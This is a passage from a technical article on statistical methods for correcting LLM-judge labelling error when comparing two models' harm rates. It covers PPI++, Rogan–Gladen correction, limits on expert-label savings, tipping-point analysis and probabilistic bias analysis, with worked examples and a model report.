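| | Math, Mistral Large | Math, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3 and on Qwen | 0.40 and 0.52 | 0.64 and 0.67 | 0.09 and 0.38 | 0.18 and 0.53 |
| True difference | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
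| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to 3.7) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | +13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

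In biology, both judges rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% to 3% of Qwen's. In a comparison of harm rates, this would correspond to a judge raising far more false alarms on one model than on the other. A judge's preference for its own model family can't explain the gap, since the Mistral judge rejected Gemma 3's correct answers as often as the Gemma judge did. Shared correction, which used labels from Qwen's answers only, made the error in the raw comparison about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. Separate correction avoided a confident wrong answer, but its intervals were too wide to be useful.

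PPI++ gave the right direction but estimated the gap at about 14 points instead of 4.8. Because J was so low on Gemma 3, the method relied mostly on the labeled questions. Its estimates average out close to the true gap over many random splits of the questions, but Fiedler used only one. The estimates for both judges were off by about the same amount, so the labeled questions were probably unrepresentative.

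Fiedler proposes checking J and ΔJ before trusting any corrected comparison. In biology, the intervals for ΔJ excluded zero (−0.46 to −0.13 for Mistral Large), correctly indicating that the models should not share a correction. In math, both intervals included zero, yet shared correction produced a significant difference between two nearly equal models. In law, Mistral Large's raw labels gave a difference of +2.5 points, close to the true +2.6, but only because the judge overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points. Fiedler therefore treats the two diagnostics as warnings, not as proof that a comparison is sound.

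For rare harms, ΔJ is a poor warning too. In the masking case, J differs by only 0.009 between the models (0.880 on A and 0.871 on B), yet shared calibration erases the whole difference in their harm rates. The evaluator should look at the false-positive rates directly.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that with large random samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than basic prediction-powered inference for any imperfect judge with a positive J. PPI++ is at least as precise as either and reaches the best precision possible without further assumptions. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which fits the harm rate and the judge's error rates together, is equally precise, as is the verdict weighting described earlier as the correction for verification bias.

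Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits. PPI++ and the equivalent methods gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labeled votes. The usual formula, applied to those votes alone, would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so these weak judges (J between 0.14 and 0.46) added no visible precision.

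Dorner and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited judged outputs, no unbiased method can make n random expert labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the reference labels. If the judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

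Safety tests easily meet this condition, because "success" means a harmless output. In the running example, model B is harmless 99% of the time, and the judge agrees with the experts on 97.9% of its outputs. The value of 1/(1 − ρ²) is 1.7 for A and 1.4 for B. If both harm rates were ten times lower, it would be less than 1.1 for both, and the judge would add almost nothing to random expert labels. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on two benchmarks, the savings exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

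There are two main ways around the limit. One is to use a judge with fewer false positives. If its false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, each random expert label on B's outputs would be worth about five. The other is to choose which outputs experts read, because the proof assumes they label a random sample. The table shows the masking case with 10,000 judged outputs and 1,000 expert labels per model, assuming the two models' outputs are independent.

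| Method | Standard error of the difference (true value 1.0 point) |
|---|---|
| Separate Rogan–Gladen, random labels | 0.86 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference, random labels | 0.76 points |
| Expert count alone, random labels | 0.54 points |
| PPI++, random labels | 0.45 points |
| All 376 flags and 624 random passed outputs, weighted by verdict | 0.27 points |

The choice of outputs matters more here than the choice of formula. Only the last method puts the expected difference more than three standard errors from zero. The constrained estimate in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* helps less, since without stratification it lowered the mean squared error by at most about 9%.

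### Choosing a method

If experts can label new outputs from both models, the evaluator should have them read most or all of the flagged outputs and a random sample of the passed ones, then weight the results by verdict. If labels already exist for a random sample of each model's outputs, PPI++ is better. Both methods use separate labels for each model and remain valid when the judge's errors differ between the models.

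Separate Rogan–Gladen correction is for cases where the validation set contains a different share of harmful outputs from the test set and the evaluator can't reweight it. The shares may differ, for instance, because the evaluator collected harmful examples on purpose. The examples must still come from the model under test and represent its harmful and harmless outputs, and J should be high for both models. The evaluator also needs enough harmless examples to estimate the false-positive rate to within a small fraction of the harm rate. Explicit estimates of the error rates also show how the judge fails and help evaluators choose a better one, which is why Feng, Shen and colleagues accept lower statistical power than prediction-powered methods offer.

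Direct expert labeling is best when J is near zero on either model, or when a pilot sample shows that 1/(1 − ρ²) is barely above 1. The evaluator then estimates each model's harm rate from expert labels on a random sample of its outputs, without using the judge. Shared correction is defensible only if the judge's error rates on the two models have passed an equivalence test with a margin small enough that a difference within it would not change the conclusion.

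## Testing how much judge error a conclusion survives

Sometimes an evaluator has too few expert labels to estimate the judge's error rates on models A and B, or has labels only on other models' outputs. The error rates cannot be estimated from the flagged rates alone. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software, explains that researchers have to bring in error rates from outside the observed data. But the evaluator can still calculate how different the judge's error rates on the two models would have to be to overturn the conclusion, and then consider whether a difference that large is plausible.

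### The tipping point

A tipping-point analysis works backward from the result, much as Crayton counted how many changed labels would erase an effect. In the running example, the judge flags 3.76% of A's outputs and 2.88% of B's. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 on both models and its false-positive rate on A is 2%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives A a corrected rate of 2.0%. B's corrected rate is the same when

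(0.0288 − fB) / (0.90 − fB) = 0.02, so fB = 0.0108 / 0.98 = 1.1%.

If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of B's harmless outputs, A is twice as harmful as B. At a rate of 1.1%, the models are equally harmful, and below that B is worse. At 1.6%, A is still worse by about half a percentage point, but the 95% interval for the difference just reaches zero.

Because harm is rare, sensitivity would have to change much more than the false-positive rate to reach the tipping point. With a false-positive rate of 2% on both models, the judge's sensitivity on B would have to be as low as 46% for the models to be equally harmful.

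An evaluator could find the judge error rate at which the difference in harm rates becomes too small to affect a release decision, rather than the rate at which it disappears. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026) took a similar approach, calculating how much unrecorded stress in its comparison group would make the observed results compatible with true hazard ratios of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5.

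*Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) raises several objections to this approach. The approach shows whether judge error could explain a result, but gives no plausible range for the true difference. Knowing the tipping point can also bias the researcher's view of which error rates are plausible. An evaluator who has just learned that 1.1% would erase the result may find reasons to think 1.1% unlikely. The evaluator should therefore write down the plausible range for each error rate before calculating the tipping point.

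### A grid over both models' error rates

The false-positive rate on A may be uncertain too. The table shows the corrected difference (A minus B, in percentage points) for combinations of the two false-positive rates, with sensitivity still at 0.90.

| | f on B: 1.0% | f on B: 1.5% | f on B: 2.0% | f on B: 2.5% | f on B: 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f on A: 1.0% | +0.99 | +1.54 | +2.10 | +2.67 | impossible |
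| f on A: 1.5% | +0.44 | +0.99 | +1.55 | +2.12 | impossible |
| f on A: 2.0% | −0.11 | +0.44 | +1.00 | +1.57 | impossible |
| f on A: 2.5% | −0.67 | −0.12 | +0.44 | +1.01 | impossible |
| f on A: 3.0% | −1.24 | −0.69 | −0.13 | +0.44 | impossible |

The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the judge's false-positive rates on the two models. When those rates are equal, whether at 1% or 2.5%, A's estimated harm rate is about 1 point higher than B's. A remains worse unless the judge's false-positive rate on A is at least 0.9 points higher than on B. An evaluator who is unsure of the false-positive rate but confident that it is nearly the same on both models can still conclude that A is worse.

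The last column is impossible because, when J is positive, an f above the flagged rate would make the true harm rate negative. The false-positive rate is therefore at most 3.76% on A and 2.88% on B, apart from sampling error in the flagged rates. Either model could still be worse, since with a sensitivity of 0.90 these limits allow a true difference anywhere from −3.2 to +4.2 points.

### A bound from the ratios of the error rates

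A grid over both sensitivities and both false-positive rates would have four dimensions. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, reduce these to one number. For two models, let M be the larger of SeA/SeB and fA/fB. If A is truly at least as harmful as B, then

true ratio ≥ flagged ratio / M.

Each of A's error rates is at most M times B's, so A's flagged rate is at most M times what it would be if the judge had B's error rates on A's outputs. If the judge had B's error rates on both models, the flagged ratio could not exceed the true ratio, because false positives only move it toward 1.

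In the running example, the ratio of A's flagged rate to B's is 3.76/2.88, or 1.31. Judge error can therefore explain the whole difference only if the judge is at least 1.31 times as likely to flag a harmful output from A as one from B, or at least 1.31 times as likely to flag a harmless output from A as one from B. If the evaluator is confident that neither ratio exceeds 1.2, and that J is positive on B, then A's harm rate must be at least 1.09 times B's, before allowing for sampling error.

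The difference can remain even after the threshold is crossed. If sensitivity is equal, the false-positive rate on A must be 1.8 times the rate on B (2.0% against 1.1%) to erase the difference. A ratio of 1.31 is enough only if sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both higher on A by that factor, for example with sensitivities of 0.90 on A and 0.69 on B, and false-positive rates of 2.00% and 1.53%.

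The evaluator can apply the same test to the lower confidence limit of the flagged ratio, which is 1.12 here. It can take far less error to extend the interval to 1 than to explain away the estimate. VanderWeele and Li give the example of a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which women with little social support had 1.51 times the odds of depression during pregnancy (95% interval 1.03 to 2.22). Using a related bound for errors in measuring the exposure, which has extra conditions, they calculate that explaining away the estimate would take an error ratio of 1.51, but extending the interval to 1 would take only 1.03.

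For rare harms the bound offers little protection, because false positives have already pulled the flagged ratio close to 1.

### Drawing the error rates from distributions

Neither a tipping point nor a grid takes account of some error rates being more plausible than others. Correcting with one best guess is worse, since it treats the guess as certain and so, as Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* warns, leads to overconfidence. Probabilistic bias analysis instead draws the error rates repeatedly from distributions. Fox, Lash and Greenland published an influential version for misclassified data in 2005. For two models, it works as follows:

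1. Choose a distribution for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on each model, and a correlation between the two models' rates.
2. Draw one value for each of the four rates.
3. Redraw both flagged rates to represent sampling error. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (2026) does this by repeating its analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples.
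4. Correct each flagged rate with the error rates drawn for that model.
5. If either corrected rate is below 0% or above 100%, mark the draw as impossible and discard it.
6. Otherwise, record the corrected difference.
7. Repeat many thousands of times. Report the median, the range containing the middle 95% of the differences, and the share of draws discarded.

*SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias analysis*, by Fox, Maclehose and Lash, provides code for studies with misclassified yes-or-no variables. The R package episensr automates similar calculations.

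The shape of the distributions matters less than their center and spread, but some shapes are hard to defend. Lash and colleagues criticize the uniform distribution because, with a lower bound of 0.60, it makes a sensitivity of 0.599 impossible but 0.601 as likely as 0.80. They also show how to turn an expert's opinion into a distribution. If an expert expects the false-positive rate to lie between 5% and 20%, the analyst can use a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, which gives a median of about 10%. But they warn that experts are often overconfident, and advise analysts to read the validation studies themselves.

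When the labelled outputs come from other models, the distribution needs to cover both the standard error of the judge's average error rate, s, and the true variation in that rate between models, τ. Its standard deviation for a new model is √(s² + τ²). An evaluator with 10,000 harmless outputs from earlier models might know the average false-positive rate to within 0.14 points, but can't predict a new model's rate that precisely if the rate typically varies by 0.4 points between models.

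### The correlation between the two models' error rates

Suppose the evaluator expects a false-positive rate of 2% on each model, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and a sensitivity of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.03. All the distributions are normal, and each model has 10,000 judged outputs. The evaluator must still assume a correlation between the judge's error rates on A and B. The table gives approximate results for different values of this correlation, using the same value for sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The median difference is about 1.0 percentage point in every row.

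| Correlation | Implied variation in f between models (τ) | 95% interval for the difference | Draws in which A is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 points | −0.4 to 2.3 points | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 points | −0.1 to 2.0 points | 97% |
| 0.8 | 0.18 points | 0.2 to 1.8 points | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | over 99.9% |

The interval excludes zero only if the correlation is above about 0.6. With independent draws, the judge is often much stricter with one model than with the other, which widens the interval. With a correlation of 1, the judge has the same error rates on both models in every draw, so the analysis leaves out the difference in error rates that it is meant to test. The interval is then almost the same as if the error rates were known exactly.

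Lash and colleagues argue that when researchers use the same instrument in both groups, a higher sensitivity in one usually implies a higher sensitivity in the other. They therefore recommend assuming a high positive correlation between the two sensitivities, and consider independence unreasonable. The same argument partly applies to one judge labeling two models, but the judge's error rates can still differ widely between them. In Fiedler's biology test, for example, the same judges rejected about 25% of one model's correct answers and at most 3% of the other's.

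The evaluator can estimate τ instead of guessing the correlation. If the two models share the uncertainty about the judge's average error rate (standard deviation s), and each also deviates from that average independently (standard deviation τ), the correlation equals s²/(s² + τ²). More labels on other models reduce s but not τ, so they lower the correlation but leave the uncertainty about the gap between A's and B's error rates unchanged. Only labels on A and B can reduce the uncertainty about that gap.

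### Assuming equal error in a study of diet

A recent study shows how much a correction can depend on whether error is assumed to be equal across groups. Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes*, analyzed data from 11,180 American adults. Of those who called themselves vegetarian, 68% reported eating meat, poultry or fish when asked to list what they had eaten on one or two days. Measured against those lists, self-report had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%. The researchers ran three versions of a probabilistic bias analysis. The first assumed that sensitivity and specificity were the same in people with and without each health problem, and the second let them differ. The third also allowed unequal error but used predictive values, the shares of self-reported vegetarians and non-vegetarians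 whose food lists matched their self-report. It gave estimates similar to the second's, with narrower intervals. The table shows odds ratios for vegetarians compared with others, with 95% intervals, from the uncorrected analysis and the first two versions.

| Health problem | Uncorrected | Equal error | Unequal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bone density | 1.11 (0.76–1.63) | 2.16 (1.06–4.94) | 1.33 (0.45–3.54) |
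| High cholesterol | 0.78 (0.53–1.15) | 0.61 (0.33–1.04) | 0.87 (0.35–2.02) |
| Depression | 0.76 (0.45–1.29) | 1.09 (0.41–2.48) | 1.49 (0.34–4.86) |
| Poor bowel health | 1.00 (0.70–1.41) | 1.40 (0.62–3.16) | 1.08 (0.34–3.05) |

If the error rates are assumed to be equal, vegetarians appear to have twice the odds of low bone density, and the interval excludes 1. If the rates are allowed to differ, the estimate is much smaller and the interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The second assumption fits the data better, because the error rates did differ between people with and without each problem. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the error rates narrowed the intervals but barely changed the estimates. The reference was weak, because someone who eats no meat for two days is not necessarily a vegetarian.

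### What impossible draws mean

In the simulation for models A and B, about 2% of draws are impossible, nearly all because the false-positive rate drawn for B exceeds B's flagged rate. Discarding so few makes little difference. But if the evaluator had expected a false-positive rate of 2.5% on B, about 19% of draws would be impossible. The average rate among the remaining draws would be 2.4%, so the evaluator would be using a different distribution from the one they declared.

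The software guide *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* credits Fox and colleagues' 2005 paper with the advice to shift the distributions for sensitivity and specificity upward if more than 10% of draws are impossible. This reduces the number of impossible draws, but the evaluator is then adjusting the assumptions to fit the data. Lash and colleagues ask researchers to report the share of draws they discarded, and to say so if those draws influenced their choice of distributions.

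Goldstein and colleagues object that discarding impossible draws is only a partial solution, because it treats all the remaining draws as equally likely even though some fit the data much better. Weighting each draw by its fit to the data would help, and they regard a full Bayesian analysis as the eventual answer. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* notes that the two approaches give nearly identical results when the data carry little information about the error rates. A large share of impossible draws is a sign that the data carry such information.

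In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) tested stroke-detection software on 1,419 brain scans. To see how errors in the reference diagnoses might have affected their results, they assumed that those diagnoses caught about 92% of strokes. The outcome was extreme, since only 15 of 50,000 draws were possible and six of the nine combinations in their grid were impossible.

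This happened because the software had flagged only 2 of the 1,218 scans that the reference labeled stroke-free. If the reference had missed 8% of strokes, and the software had caught its usual 59% of those, it should have flagged about ten. Halil and colleagues conclude that the reference must have caught more than 98% of strokes. But their calculation assumes that the software and the reference err independently. If both tend to miss the same faint strokes, the reference could be much less sensitive and the software would still flag few of the strokes that the reference missed. An evaluator with many impossible draws should therefore question the error model as well as the distributions.

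### Distributions chosen to suit a conclusion

A developer could choose distributions that favor the conclusion it wants. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.8, lowering the expected false-positive rate on B from 2.0% to 1.5% reduces the share of draws in which A is worse from 99% to 86%. The interval becomes −0.4 to 1.2 points. Either rate might look reasonable to a reader who saw only that one.

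Declaring the distributions before scoring the models makes it harder to choose ones that favor a particular result, although a developer who knows the judge well can still predict which choices will help. The evaluator should also report the tipping point, which doesn't depend on the distributions. A reader who disagrees with the expected false-positive rate of 2% on B can then compare their own estimate with the tipping point of 1.1%. Lash and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different centers and spreads. For model comparisons, the evaluator should vary the correlation too.

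Some methods set firm limits on the judge's error rates instead of giving them distributions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* finds the harm rate and error rates that best fit the human and judge labels together, keeping the error rates within set bounds. By default, the bounds are 75% intervals calculated from the same human labels. Tight bounds reduce random error, but the paper proves that fixing the error rates at wrong values leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. When harm is rare, most of this bias comes from a wrong false-positive rate. The method estimates one model's harm rate at a time, so comparing two models requires correct bounds for each.

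### Reporting the comparison

Lash and colleagues consider bias analysis essential when a report recommends an action and plausible biases could change the decision. They advise researchers to restate the assumptions before interpreting the results, and not to present the analysis as proof that bias does or does not explain a finding. A report on the running example could read:

> On the same 10,000 prompts, the judge flagged 3.76% of model A's outputs and 2.88% of model B's, a difference of 0.88 percentage points (95% interval 0.38 to 1.38). The evaluators had no expert labels on either model. Before scoring the outputs, they used labels on earlier models to set the judge's expected false-positive rate at 2% (standard deviation 0.4 points) and sensitivity at 0.90 (standard deviation 0.03), with a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's error rates on the two models. Under these assumptions,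 A's true harm rate is 1.0 point higher than B's (95% simulation interval 0.2 to 1.8), after discarding the roughly 2% of draws that were impossible. The interval includes zero if the correlation is below about 0.6. The models would be equally harmful if the judge wrongly flagged 2.0% of A's harmless outputs but only 1.1% of B's, and the evaluators have no labels that rule this out. The results suggest that A is more harmful than B but do not establish it.
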